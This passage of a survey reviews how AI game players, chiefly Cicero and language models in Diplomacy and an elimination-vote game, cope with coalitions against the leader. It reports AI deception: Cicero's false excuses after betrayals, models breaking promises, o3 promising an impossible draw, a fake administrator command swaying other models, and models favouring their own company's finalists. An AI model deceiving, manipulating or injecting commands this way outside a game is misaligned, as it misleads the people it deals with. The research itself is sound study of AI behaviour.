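By 2025, a language model could outplay these earlier programs without looking ahead during play. *DipLLM* describes a model that writes orders for one unit at a time, taking into account the orders it has already written, which makes the enormous number of possible combinations manageable. To produce its training data, the researchers had DipNet play games and rated possible orders with a search that favoured human-like play, as Diplodocus does. They estimate that DipLLM needed 1.5% as much training data as Cicero.

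The researchers ran one-against-six tests between five programs, with search switched off for all of them.

| Program | Average score |
|---|---|
| DipLLM | 23.0% |
| Cicero, playing without messages | 20.8% |
| DNVI, which began with human games and continued with self-play | 6.6% |
| DORA | 5.7% |
| DipNet | 1.8% |

DipLLM also scored above 14.3% against six copies of Cicero that did use search, at every amount of search the researchers tried. DORA's low score is hard to interpret because it played without the search it normally relies on, and most of the other programs had learned from human games.

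All the opponents in these tests were programs. People might recognise a language model's habits and combine against it, or fail to understand its signals, and the scores can't show which would happen.

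## Diplomacy with negotiation: Cicero and the language models that followed

Once players can send private messages, they can agree to stop a leader instead of guessing at each other's plans. The leader can also use messages to win over anyone who might join the opposition. Cicero, the program that Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues built in 2022, scored nearly twice an equal share in games with people who did not know one player was a program, although it coordinated less well with its allies than the human players did. Language models that have played the game since then often break the promises that a coalition depends on, and in one recorded game a model gave in to a stronger one when it could have resisted.

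### How Cicero chose its moves and messages

Cicero had two main parts, a planner that chose orders and a language model that wrote messages. Both learned from games on webDiplomacy. The dataset had 125,261 games, and 40,408 of them included a total of nearly 13 million messages.

On each turn, Cicero went through these steps:

1. A model trained to imitate people guessed each player's orders from the board and from the messages that player had exchanged with Cicero.
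2. A search like the one in Diplodocus shifted these guesses towards orders that would benefit the player giving them.
3. Cicero chose its own orders as the best reply to the predictions, with a slight preference for orders that fitted what it had told people.
4. For each player it wrote to, Cicero considered the orders that player might plausibly give and picked the ones that would help Cicero most.
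5. The language model wrote a message to fit both sets of orders, Cicero's and the partner's.
6. Filters rejected messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or would hurt Cicero's position.

Cicero revised its plan every time it sent or received a message, and played its latest plan at the end of the turn.

The second step makes Cicero harder to trick. The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (2022) describes a position in which the imitation model gave a 94% chance that England would send an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send it to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the model's estimate changed to an 85% chance that the army would go to Belgium. People rarely send such a message unless they have an agreement, so the model had learned to treat it as evidence of one. The planner avoids this mistake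 by checking whether the orders would be good for England.

Cicero estimated whether the sender of a message would gain by breaking their word, rather than trying to judge whether the message was a lie. In one example, Cicero played France and offered to end a fight with England. If England agreed to leave the English Channel in return for France pulling back a fleet, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would leave, and pulled the fleet back. If England refused, Cicero predicted a 90% chance of an attack and attacked first. If England asked France to move two armies away from the coast as well, Cicero pulled back the fleet but kept the armies where they were.

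Cicero also had to allow for other players' private conversations, which it couldn't see. It assumed that the victim of a planned attack did not know about the plan. For the other players, it sampled 1,000 combinations of orders and gave more weight to those that people who had talked to each other would tend to play. It could therefore anticipate some joint attacks on itself. But it used messages only to predict and plan the current turn, and did not consider how they might affect its relationships later in the game.

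The researchers labelled each message in the training games with the orders it implied, so that the language model would learn to write messages that matched a plan. They based the labels on conversations in which the players seemed to be telling the truth. Experts judged messages written for 126 positions and found that 93% of Cicero's messages fitted its plan, compared with 76% for a language model that saw neither the plan nor the board.

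### Silence as a tactic

A group of 16 classifiers that looked for nonsense rejected about 53% of Cicero's candidate messages in live games. Another filter estimated whether a message would lower Cicero's expected score, for example by warning a player of an attack.

According to Markus Zijlstra, the expert player who described Diplodocus's habits to Dharna and colleagues, this last filter gave Cicero an unplanned tactic. When Cicero had decided to betray a player, any honest message would have revealed the plan, so the filter rejected all such messages and Cicero stopped writing to that player. On the next turn, it quite often apologised and claimed not to have seen the player's message in time. People often say this after a silence, and Cicero probably learned it from the training games.

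Zijlstra says the excuse worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero didn't repeat it with the same player. The victim would often treat the move as a mistake and keep cooperating, while Cicero kept its gains. A coalition is much harder to form against a strong player who can take something from an ally without losing the ally. Zijlstra's account comes from watching the program, and he gives no count of how often this happened.

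### Forty anonymous games

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in a webDiplomacy league. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and games lasted up to two hours. If nobody had won by the end of the game year 1908, after 16 turns of movement, the game ended and the players divided the points by sum-of-squares scoring. Cicero sent 5,277 messages, about 130 per game.

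Cicero's average score was 25.8%, or 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%. Bakhtin and colleagues emphasise that this was more than twice its human opponents' average of 12.4%. That comparison makes Cicero's lead look larger than it was, because any player who averages 25% leaves an average of 12.5% for each of the other six.

Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five. The person ahead of it in that group had an average score of 35% over 11 games. Cicero also came first in an eight-game tournament with 21 participants, which ranked players by the average of their best three games.

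The researchers report average scores but not how many games Cicero won outright. The same average could come from very different records. A player who always finished with 7 centres against rivals with 8, 6, 5, 4 and 4 would score 24% without finishing first in any game. The results therefore don't show how often Cicero was far enough ahead to give the others a reason to stop it.

### What anonymity and short games prevented

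The players could not see each other's usernames, and the researchers did not tell them that a program was playing. One person mentioned after a game that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but no message during the games showed that anyone suspected it.

As in the Diplodocus tournament, the researchers worried that people would treat a known program differently. In their earlier experiments without messages, several players said they had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. The 40 games used hidden usernames, so they show how people treat a strong player they take to be human. The hidden usernames also protected the best human players, whose reputations might otherwise have made them targets.

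The short games probably also reduced the danger to a leader. With only 16 turns, a leader has less time to reach 18 centres, so the others have less need to act together. They also have less time to notice a leader, agree on a plan and carry it out. However, the fixed ending increases the danger on the last turn, when a player can betray a leading ally without fear of revenge.

Five-minute turns also favour a program that can hold several conversations at once. The researchers gave Cicero a separate machine for each of the other players, so it could write to all six at the same time, while a person has to divide the five minutes among them. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes, and they expect longer negotiations to be harder for it.

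### Did Cicero gather allies?

Meta, Cicero's developer, describes a game in which the program used its relationships with other players to keep an ally in check. *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)*, a forum post from the day of the announcement, quotes Meta as saying that people often preferred working with Cicero to working with other people, but neither page gives a figure for how often.

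The supplement gives better evidence because it reports how often players supported each other's units. It also reports what two alternatives to Cicero would have ordered in the same games. The table shows averages per game.

| Player | Supports between players that changed the result | Supports for a move that the other player actually made |
|---|---|---|
| Human opponents | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| Cicero | 1.5 | 2.6 |
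| Cicero's plans before that turn's messages | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Diplodocus-High, which ignores messages | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Talking helped Cicero coordinate, since it managed about 25% more matching supports than it had planned before the turn's messages. Its human opponents still coordinated better, yet Cicero outscored them. It needed some cooperation, but its advantage therefore came from better planning rather than better alliances.

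### How much did the messages matter?

Bakhtin and colleagues tested this in simulated games, 280 for each pairing. The opponents were either six programs that imitated people, including their messages, or six copies of Cicero.

| Lone player | Among six imitation players | Among six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero, sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
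| Cicero, sending no messages | 13.7% | not tested |
| Cicero, neither sending nor considering messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Diplodocus-High | 11.3% | not tested |

Among the imitation players, Cicero scored below an equal share when it sent no messages. Diplodocus-High, which had come first in a tournament where nobody could talk, did even worse. A strong planner can lose its advantage when only the other players can make agreements.

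These results probably exaggerate how much messages would matter among people. The imitation players had learned that people who send many friendly messages usually act in a friendly way. Cicero gained by writing more often, whatever it wrote, and a version that ignored its plans and skipped the filters scored just as well. The copies of Cicero were much harder to win over, since they checked whether an agreement would benefit them.

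Another test measured how much ordinary cooperation helps weaker players. Six programs that imitated human players faced one that used search. The search program took 53% of the points when the six chose their orders separately. When they chose jointly, as people do after talking, its share fell to 48%, still more than three times an equal share. A deliberate coalition might do better, because the six were copying the way people usually cooperate and had no plan to bring the stronger player down.

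Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, re-examined how much Cicero's messages contributed to its results. They first ran 180 games, each with seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages and four of which could not. Depending on the game, the three wrote ordinary messages, sent only the parts about moves, or sent random messages from old games.

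Messages about moves helped most, but added only 0.2 centres on average, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia, the power in the middle of the range, added 2.8 centres. The researchers concluded that Cicero's results came from its tactics.

That result fits the small gain from extra messages among six Ciceros, but a Cicero that ignored all messages lost about four points there. The difference may arise because each talking copy in the 180 games had only two others that could reply, while the silent Cicero played with six players who could all talk to each other. Neither study tested a silent Cicero among people who were negotiating, so the value of its messages to people remains uncertain.

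### Games with people who knew about the program

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games in which people knew they were facing a program. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Turns lasted up to ten minutes, and games usually ended after 14 movement turns. Players marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, flagged received messages they thought were lies, and guessed which opponents were programs.

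A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. But Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so its copies would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. In that case, they would have won 20 or more only about 1% of the time, so Cicero was probably the better player, but its win rate of over 80% makes the gap look larger than it was.

The average number of centres at the end also favours Cicero for every power.

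| Power | People | Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 |

People did about as well as Cicero when playing Italy, but much worse when playing Austria or Turkey. Some of these averages come from very few games. People played France 14 times and England only five.

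To measure persuasion, the researchers asked players to enter their planned orders before any negotiation. A suggestion counted as persuasive if the other player dropped the original plan and did what the message proposed. A program identified these cases, and about 81% of those it found were correct.

| Who made the suggestion | Who received it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 21.1% |
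| Cicero | Person | 10.9% |
| Person | Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 7.0% |

Cicero changed people's plans about half as often as other people did. This supports the view that Cicero's main strength was planning. Cicero was also hard to talk out of a plan, which would protect it against a rival trying to mislead it but would make it a less flexible partner.

### People treated the program worse

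The players in these games learned to recognise Cicero. Their guesses scored 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end of the game, where 1 means perfect identification. Even people playing against it for the first time reached 0.77.

Human players suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But the researchers' detector found broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other. These rates are rough because the detector was right only about half the time when it flagged a message.

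People also lied more to Cicero than to each other. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, and 45 of their messages to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages people sent, but people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. As shares of the messages sent to each kind of player, the rates are about 5.3% and 2.0%, a smaller gap than in the published figures. The researchers think people lied more to Cicero because they believed it would not hold a grudge.

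This is the best available evidence that people treat a known program differently, but it doesn't show whether they would unite to defeat it. An average game had about four Ciceros and three people, so if the people had combined against the leading Cicero, another Cicero might have won. Nobody has published a series comparable to the 40 league games in which the players face a single Cicero and know which player it is.

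### Programs that break agreements and programs that punish them

A coalition lasts only if its members keep their agreements. In 2022, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, studied this in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, using programs that could make simple formal agreements about their moves but could not chat.

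Programs that could make agreements did better than programs that couldn't. But a program that made agreements and then broke them did better still, at the expense of the honest ones. The researchers tried having the honest programs either stop making agreements with any program that had broken one, or punish it for the rest of the game by choosing moves partly to lower its score. Punishment worked better and removed most of the gain from cheating.

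They also let a program learn when to cheat against opponents who would punish it. It kept nearly all its agreements and broke the few others mostly late in the game, when its opponents had little chance to punish it. The punishment falls on a player who breaks promises, whether or not that player is the strongest, so a strong player who keeps its word would escape it. Punishing also lowers the punisher's own score, which invites buck-passing.

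### Language models without special training

Cicero needed years of records of human play. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) showed that general language models could play complete games without special training. Its test harness, the software that runs the game, describes the board to the models in text, lists the legal moves and lets them exchange messages before they give orders. A model also keeps a private diary and rates each rival on a scale from enemy to ally.

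For the main benchmark, the researchers had each tested model play France, while six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small model from Mistral, played the other powers. They ran 20 games per model, with three rounds of messages per turn, and stopped each game in 1925 if nobody had won. The score adds the years a model survived to its final number of centres, with a bonus for an early win. Judging by the size of the scores, the years appear to count from 1900, so surviving to 1925 with 16 centres would be worth 41 points.

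OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 41.2, followed by Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 at 40.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 39.5. Mistral-Small scored 31.1. The leaders' scores have margins of error of about three points, so the test can't rank them reliably, but it does distinguish them from the weakest models.

This is another one-against-six test, but this time the six could send messages and so could form a coalition. They were not instructed to watch for the strongest player.

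Instructions mattered almost as much as the choice of model. By default, many models order their units to stay put. With a prompt that strongly encouraged attacks, Devstral-Small won nine out of ten games as France, up from three out of ten. Any coalition its aggression provoked was too weak to prevent those wins.

### Did the models turn against the leader?

Duffy and colleagues compared the ratings that models gave each other with the size of their armies. Other players' opinions of a power usually worsened slightly as it grew. The growing power's own opinions changed more, and it came to see nearly everyone else as an enemy while many of them were still fairly neutral toward it. The models were therefore slow to see the leader as a common threat.

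Of the two highest scorers, o3 stayed on good terms with other players even when it was large, and Kimi-K2 did not. The researchers wondered whether good relations might hold a strong player back by making it reluctant to take centres from its friends, so they repeated the test without messages. o3 then beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points (p = 0.021), compared with 0.65 points (p = 0.79) when players could send messages. The result fits the idea, but with 20 games per model the change in the gap could easily be chance.

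In a separate experiment, the researchers tested whether a player facing a coalition could improve its standing by negotiating. They set up a position in 1920 in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one round of negotiation, using a method the researchers chose, and Mistral-Small played all the other powers. Honest arguments and appeals to fairness or empathy achieved very little. Lies changed the ratings in 11% of attempts, and a fake administrator's command to obey Turkey worked in 31%.

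A trick that no human player would fall for could therefore break a coalition of weak models. But the researchers counted any improvement in a rating as a success and didn't test whether the other players stopped attacking. They also tested only one model as the target.

### Promises that coalitions need

Duffy and colleagues also checked how often models kept their promises, using eight games for each of four models. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises, and another judged whether the model's next orders kept them. The table shows the percentage of promises the models broke.

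| Model | Promise to defend or not attack | Promise to stay out of a conflict | Promise of a joint attack | Promise to support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

A coalition against a leader depends mostly on joint attacks and support, and the models broke promises of these kinds most often. They were better at keeping promises to leave each other alone. An alliance of such players would pose little threat to a leader, even if all of them joined it.

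Some of these failures were probably mistakes rather than lies. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and between 6% and 14% of the models' orders in the benchmark were invalid. Support orders are the hardest to write correctly. Repeated checks of the judge also agreed only 84% of the time. But an ally who gives the wrong order by mistake helps no more than one who lied.

### Giving way to a stronger player

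Duffy and colleagues describe two games in which a stronger model got its way by making threats. In the first, Kimi-K2 played France and Devstral-Small played Italy. In 1906, France told Italy to withdraw two armies or face a full invasion. Italy did everything France asked and let a French army into Tuscany, next to Rome. In 1908, that army attacked Rome. In its private diary, Kimi-K2 had described the army as a threat to Italy and the move as preparation for further expansion.

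In the second game, Kimi-K2 was on the other side, playing Turkey while o3 played Russia. In 1903, o3 demanded Constantinople, one of Turkey's home centres, in return for a ceasefire. Kimi-K2 agreed, although Turkey could have defended itself. Russia then moved on to Ankara and took Turkey's last centre in 1905. In its final message, Kimi-K2 accepted defeat politely and passed on information about Italy's plans.

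Political scientists call siding with the strongest power bandwagoning, and here it went badly for Turkey, which gave up the centres it would have needed to resist and then helped the player who had destroyed it. The researchers suggest that Kimi-K2 adjusts its behaviour to the strength of its opponent. That is possible, but they picked out these two games as striking, and Turkey's position in one differed from France's in the other.

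### A coalition that o3 organised

The clearest example of models combining against a leader comes from public games that the media company Every ran in 2025. Alex Duffy, who later co-wrote *Democratizing Diplomacy*, reported on them for Every that June. In one game, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning when o3 secretly organized a coalition to stop it. o3 persuaded Claude Opus 4, until then Gemini's loyal ally, to join by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow. Once the coalition had held Gemini back, o3 eliminated Claude and won the game.

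The coalition against the leader worked, but the player who had organised it was the one who gained. Claude ended up worse off than if it had stayed with a friendly leader. If o3 was the strongest player, as its results in the later benchmark suggest, the coalition helped the strongest player win by removing its main rival. The account comes from the game's organisers and describes a single game, so it does not show how often a leading model meets this kind of resistance.

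### Which kinds of talk go with success?

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (December 2025), Li, Ng and colleagues used a language model to label messages from human games on webDiplomacy with eight tactics, including discussing moves, giving reasons, building rapport, apologising and paying compliments.

All eight tactics had weak positive correlations with gaining centres in the same year. The strongest were for discussing moves (0.24) and building rapport (0.20). A program that used the tactics to predict whether a player would gain centres was right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

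Eventual winners also used the tactics more often than losers did, even when the researchers compared players with the same number of centres. Winners therefore seem to have kept negotiating as they grew, as a leader would to keep the others from uniting. But the researchers only observed these games. Talking may help people win, or people may talk more to players whose positions make them useful allies.

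When the researchers gave language models the same game positions, the models used a different mix of tactics than people did. Further training on human messages made their style more like people's. The researchers did not test whether the retrained models won more games or kept allies more easily.

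## Free-for-all games among programs: board games and elimination votes

In most games for three or more players, a player can advance alone, unlike in Diplomacy, where players need each other's units to make progress. A program in these games has to guess whether its opponents will each play for themselves or combine against it. Programs that always expected a coalition did well in some board games and very badly in others. Strong programs have won more than an equal share in games where opponents could easily have turned on them. Microsoft's Suphx finished first in 29% of its four-player mahjong games, and GPT-5.5 won 45% of its games in a seven-player contest where language models vote each other out.

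### Two assumptions about opponents

Game programs look ahead by listing their possible moves, the possible replies and so on, then estimating how good the resulting positions are. With two players, a program can assume that its opponent will choose the move that is worst for the program. With three, that assumption may be wrong, because an opponent's best move is often not the one that hurts the program most.

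Programs commonly predict opponents' moves in one of two ways. The maxⁿ method, from 1986, assumes that each player picks whatever gives them the highest score. Paranoid search, from 2000, assumes that all the opponents have formed a coalition against the player whose turn it is.

The two methods can choose different moves from the same position. *Multi-Player Games* (Sturtevant, 2003) gives an example in which Alice has three possible moves, and Bob then chooses between two outcomes. The numbers are the scores for Alice, Bob and Carol.

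| Alice's move | Outcomes Bob can choose | Alice's score if Bob plays for himself | Alice's score if Bob plays against her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (1, 3, 5) or (6, 3, 1) | 1 or 6 (Bob is indifferent) | 1 |
| Middle | (6, 4, 0) or (3, 5, 2) | 3 | 3 |
| Right | (6, 4, 0) or (1, 4, 5) | 6 or 1 (Bob is indifferent) | 1 |

Paranoid search picks the middle move, which guarantees Alice 3 points. Maxⁿ needs a rule for ties. If the rule is that an indifferent player takes the first outcome listed, maxⁿ gives the right-hand move a value of 6 points and picks it.

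Bob is a kingmaker after the right-hand move. He scores 4 either way, but he decides whether Alice comes first with 6 or Carol does with 5. If he flips a coin, Alice averages 3.5, slightly more than the middle move guarantees. If he favours Carol, Alice gets 1.

A paranoid search that reaches the end of the game finds the most Alice can guarantee against everyone else combined, which is the same idea as the team value. If it finds a win, Alice can win whatever the others do, but she may still win if it finds a loss, because the others may never combine against her.

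Paranoid search can also look further ahead in the same time, because it can skip more positions. Suppose Alice already has a move that guarantees her 3, and she finds that Bob could answer another move in a way that leaves her with 1. If she assumes Bob is out to hurt her, she can reject that move without checking his other replies. If she assumes he is playing for himself, she has to keep checking, because he may prefer a different reply.

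### Which assumption plays better?

Sturtevant compared paranoid search with maxⁿ in 600 three-player games of Chinese Checkers, in which players race their pieces across a board. Each player had six pieces on a small board. Paranoid search won over 60% of the games, compared with the 50% expected if the methods were equally good. It looked 4.9 moves ahead on average, while maxⁿ looked 3.1 ahead. Paranoid search had a smaller lead in the card game Hearts, and the two methods were evenly matched in Spades.

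The paranoid algorithm's success at Chinese Checkers doesn't show that its opponents were combining against it. Half the players in these experiments used maxⁿ, and the rest used the paranoid algorithm to protect themselves. Searching deeper probably made up for the algorithm's wrong assumption that the other players were allied against it.

In other positions, the same assumption leads to bad choices. Sturtevant gives an example from Hearts, in which players try to avoid taking points. In one position, Alice would normally take no points, but two opponents working together could make her take 6 if one of them voluntarily took 13. A paranoid program would accept a certain 5 points to avoid this risk, while most people would take the chance.

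The best method also depends on the game and the kind of search. *Visualising Multiplayer Game Spaces* (2022) summarises earlier work in which paranoid search did better than maxⁿ in four-player chess. But maxⁿ did better in three-player Chinese Checkers when researchers combined each method with Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible continuations and spends more time on the promising ones.

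The largest recent comparison is Cohen-Solal's *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games* (2026), which covers eight games with no hidden information. For each game, a learning program trained 30 neural networks to judge positions, and every search method used the same networks. Each method then played alone against two or three maxⁿ players, with 10 seconds per move, for 2,700 or 3,600 matches per game.

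A win counted as 100, a draw as 0 and a loss as −100. Most scores are negative because only one player can win. The table shows five of the games. The maxⁿ column is the baseline because it shows how a player does against opponents using the same method.

| Game | Maxⁿ | Paranoid search | New version of maxⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blokus | −47 | −37 | −45 |
| Threehex, a three-player version of Hex | −32 | −24 | −24 |
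| Hey, That's My Fish! | −28 | −25 | 6 |
| Triinversion, a three-player version of Othello | −33 | −36 | 5 |
| Quadrothello, a four-player version of Othello | −48 | −81 | −12 |
| Average of all eight games | −32.7 | −33.5 | −16.5 |

Paranoid search and ordinary maxⁿ performed almost equally on average, but their results differed widely between games. Paranoid search was among the best methods in four of the eight games. In Quadrothello, it won only about one game in ten, ignoring draws, compared with an equal share of one in four. Cohen-Solal concludes that expecting every opponent to attack you is a very poor assumption in that game.

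The new version of maxⁿ repeatedly takes the line of play that currently looks best and extends it by one move, so it searches some lines more deeply than others. It then plays the move it chose most often during the search. It was best or tied for best in all of the eight games except Blokus. It still assumes that opponents play for themselves, so its advantage came from better search, not from predicting coalitions.

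However, this experiment favours that assumption, because all the opponents used maxⁿ and the networks had learned from games in which every player used it. A paranoid program's caution might have helped if its opponents had combined against it, but Cohen-Solal did not test that.

### When to attack the leader

Neither method changes its assumption when one player pulls ahead. Zuckerman, Felner and Kraus (2009), in *Mixing Search Strategies for Multi-Player Games*, built a program called MP-Mix that does. It was designed for games with a single winner, where coming second is no better than coming last. Before each move, it estimates how well every player is doing and measures the gap between the top two. It then follows one of three rules:

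- If it leads by more than a set amount, it uses paranoid search, because the others now have a reason to attack it.
- If someone else leads by more than a set amount, it picks the move that leaves the leader worst off, even if this costs it something.
- Otherwise, it uses maxⁿ.

Suppose both limits are 10 points. With scores of 30, 15 and 12, the leader defends and the other two attack. With scores of 30, 25 and 5, everyone plays for themselves. Zuckerman and colleagues reason that in the second case the top two will weaken each other, giving the third player time to catch up.

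In a test of the idea in Hearts, each version of the program played 500 tournaments against three maxⁿ players. An equal share among the four players would be 25%.

| Fourth player | Tournaments won |
|---|---|
| MP-Mix, which both attacks and defends | 32% |
| MP-Mix, defending only | 28% |
| Maxⁿ | 23% |
| Paranoid search | 20% |
| MP-Mix, attacking only | 16% |

The version that only attacked did worst. When it attacked the leader, it weakened its own position, and the other two players moved ahead without weakening theirs. This is the same buck-passing problem as in the three-way duel.

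The version that did both scored highest, but the four-point gap between it and the defending version could be chance with this many tournaments.

MP-Mix also did well in Risk, a war game about conquering a map of 42 territories. The first experiment had six players: two used MP-Mix, two used paranoid search and two used maxⁿ. In these games, MP-Mix defended when it was well ahead but never attacked the leader. The MP-Mix pair won 43% of games, the paranoid pair 30% and the maxⁿ pair 27%. These results come from the best of several settings the researchers tried, so 43% may be slightly too high.

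In a second Risk experiment, one MP-Mix player used all three rules against five other programs, including three that came with the game software. It won 27% of 750 games, while an equal share would have been 17%. The next best program won 20%.

Zuckerman and colleagues think MP-Mix gained more in Risk than in Hearts because Risk players have more ways to hurt each other. They measured the share of positions in which a player's choice of move changes how well some opponent is doing, which was about 85% in Risk and no more than 40% in Hearts. In bingo it would be zero, since players can't affect each other's cards. A coalition against the leader needs this influence, but two games are too few to show how closely it is related to the benefit of attacking.

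These experiments are old, and Cohen-Solal did not include MP-Mix in the 2026 comparison. *The MP-Mix Algorithm*, a later journal version, adds a third game, Quoridor. Stronger game programs since then, such as Suphx, have usually learned how to treat a leader from experience instead of using a fixed rule.

### Mahjong: hindering without agreeing

In mahjong, four players draw and discard tiles, and the first to complete a winning hand takes the round. A player can also win by claiming a tile that someone else has just discarded, and in the Japanese version the discarder pays for the whole win. Players who fear that an opponent is close to winning therefore hold on to tiles the opponent might need, even if this spoils their own hands. Three players can hinder a fourth in this way without any agreement, because each wants to avoid paying.

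A game of mahjong usually lasts 8 to 12 rounds, and the final placing depends on the total score. According to *Suphx* (Li, Koyamada and colleagues, 2020), a player with a big lead may deliberately let the player in third or fourth place win one of the last rounds, which ends the round without endangering first place. Trailing players want to win rounds, so they can help the leader by pursuing their own interests.

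Suphx first learned from the games of top human players, then improved through self-play. The researchers found that the points from a single round were a poor guide for training, because a leader may be right to lose a round. They trained a separate network to predict the final placing after each round, and rewarded Suphx when its predicted placing improved. In one example, Suphx had a large lead and a good hand in the last round. It discarded the safest tile and kept first place. A version trained on round scores tried to win the round and risked its lead.

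Suphx played 5,760 games on Tenhou, a Japanese site with more than 350,000 active users, and reached 10 dan, a rank that only a little over 100 people had achieved. It placed better than human players who had reached the same rank.

| Player | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suphx | 29.3% | 27.5% | 24.4% | 18.7% |
| Top human players | 28.0% | 26.8% | 24.7% | 20.5% |

Tenhou's ranking system penalizes fourth place heavily, so avoiding fourth matters most. In long-term rank, Suphx scored 8.74 dan and the top human players 7.46. The human figure comes from games in the same room, which was open to programs and to people ranked 4 dan or higher. Suphx could not enter the room reserved for the strongest human players.

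Even with this record, Suphx came first in fewer than a third of its games. Luck accounts for much of this, as players start each round with random tiles. Li and colleagues did not measure how often opponents hindered Suphx for being in the lead. The results show that it could stay ahead despite the hindering every mahjong player faces, but they do not show whether it could withstand three players who had agreed to stop it.

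### Games where players vote each other out

Voting makes it much easier to gang up on a strong player. Nobody has to give up territory or spoil a hand, and the strong player has only one vote, like everyone else. Sturtevant mentions the television quiz *The Weakest Link*, in which contestants vote each other out between rounds. Viewers had observed informally, without a count, that the smartest players were usually voted out once they became a threat to the others.

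Murphy (2026), in *Agent Island*, had language models play a similar game, based on the television show *Survivor*. Seven different models take part under random labels, so none of them is told which models it is facing. Each of the first five rounds has four steps:

1. Each player picks another for a private conversation.
2. Each player makes a speech to everyone, arguing that it should stay.
3. Each player votes in secret to remove someone, and the player with the most votes goes out. Ties are broken at random.
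4. All the players, including those already out, update their notes on the game.

After five rounds, two players are left. Each makes a final speech, and the five eliminated players vote for the winner. A finalist therefore needs votes from players it may have helped to eliminate.

Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models and gave each model a skill number. The method assumes that a model's chance of winning is its skill divided by the total skill of all seven players. A model with a skill of 5.64 facing six models with a skill of 1 would win 48% of the time (5.64 ÷ 11.64). If two of the six had skills of 3.10 and 2.86 instead, its chance would fall to 36%. The method uses only the winner of each game, so finishing second counts the same as being eliminated first.

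| Rank | Model | Skill | 95% interval | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.5 | 5.64 | 3.73 to 7.97 | 68 of 152 |
| 2 | GPT-5.2 | 3.10 | 2.07 to 4.57 | 77 of 249 |
| 3 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.86 | 1.84 to 4.21 | 69 of 249 |

GPT-5.5 won 45% of its games, about three times the 14.3% it would have won with an equal share. The five lowest-ranked models won none of their 128 games. The ranking measures skill only by wins in this game, so it can't show by itself that generally stronger models win more. But the order roughly fits what is known about the models from elsewhere. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked above Opus 4.6, which ranked above Opus 4.5.

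### Did the strongest model draw more votes?

Murphy did not analyse whether players vote against strong models because they see them as threats, but the win counts provide partial evidence. A player has to survive all five votes to win, so GPT-5.5 must have survived in at least 45% of its games. The average survival rate is 29%, because two of the seven players survive each game. GPT-5.5 was therefore voted out less often than a typical player. The others may still have targeted it in some rounds, but not often enough to cancel out its skill at avoiding votes.

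As in the Diplomacy experiments, anonymity probably helped GPT-5.5, because the other players could not target it for its reputation. The models were told to try to win but got no reward for winning, and Murphy warns that they might behave differently if more were at stake.

Murphy published parts of one game without naming the models. In the first round, two players agreed not to vote for each other and to vote together against whoever made the weakest speech. By the third round, five players were left, and one of the two also had an agreement with a third player. A player outside this group pointed out that two of its members were using nearly identical phrases. All three members then voted that player out, saying it was too focused on alliances. They voted out the other outsider in the next round, and then two of them voted out the third.

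The three said they based their votes on the quality of the speeches, and none said that a rival was too strong. Players in this game were at risk because they were outside the coalition, not because they were ahead. This is only one game, and a model's stated reason for a vote may not be the real one.

The final votes show another way that strength and alliances can be confused. When the two finalists came from different companies, models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for the one made by their own company (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8), even though the labels hid who had made each finalist. The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI's models and 3.7 points for Anthropic's, though the Anthropic result could be due to chance.

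OpenAI made 11 of the 49 models, so its finalists often had other OpenAI models on the jury. But voters from other companies also chose the OpenAI finalist about 61% of the time, so favouritism explains only part of its models' success. Murphy notes that a model's chance of winning may depend on its opponents, which the skill numbers don't take into account.

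## How human groups and states treat the strongest

People often, but not always, ally against the strongest player. In a 1957 board-game experiment, the two weaker players allied in about two-thirds of the games in which any two players could beat the third. States have been less consistent. Coalitions defeated every ruler who tried to dominate Europe after 1500, but conquerors in ancient China and the Mediterranean overcame all their rivals, often with help from some of them.

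### Three players of unequal strength

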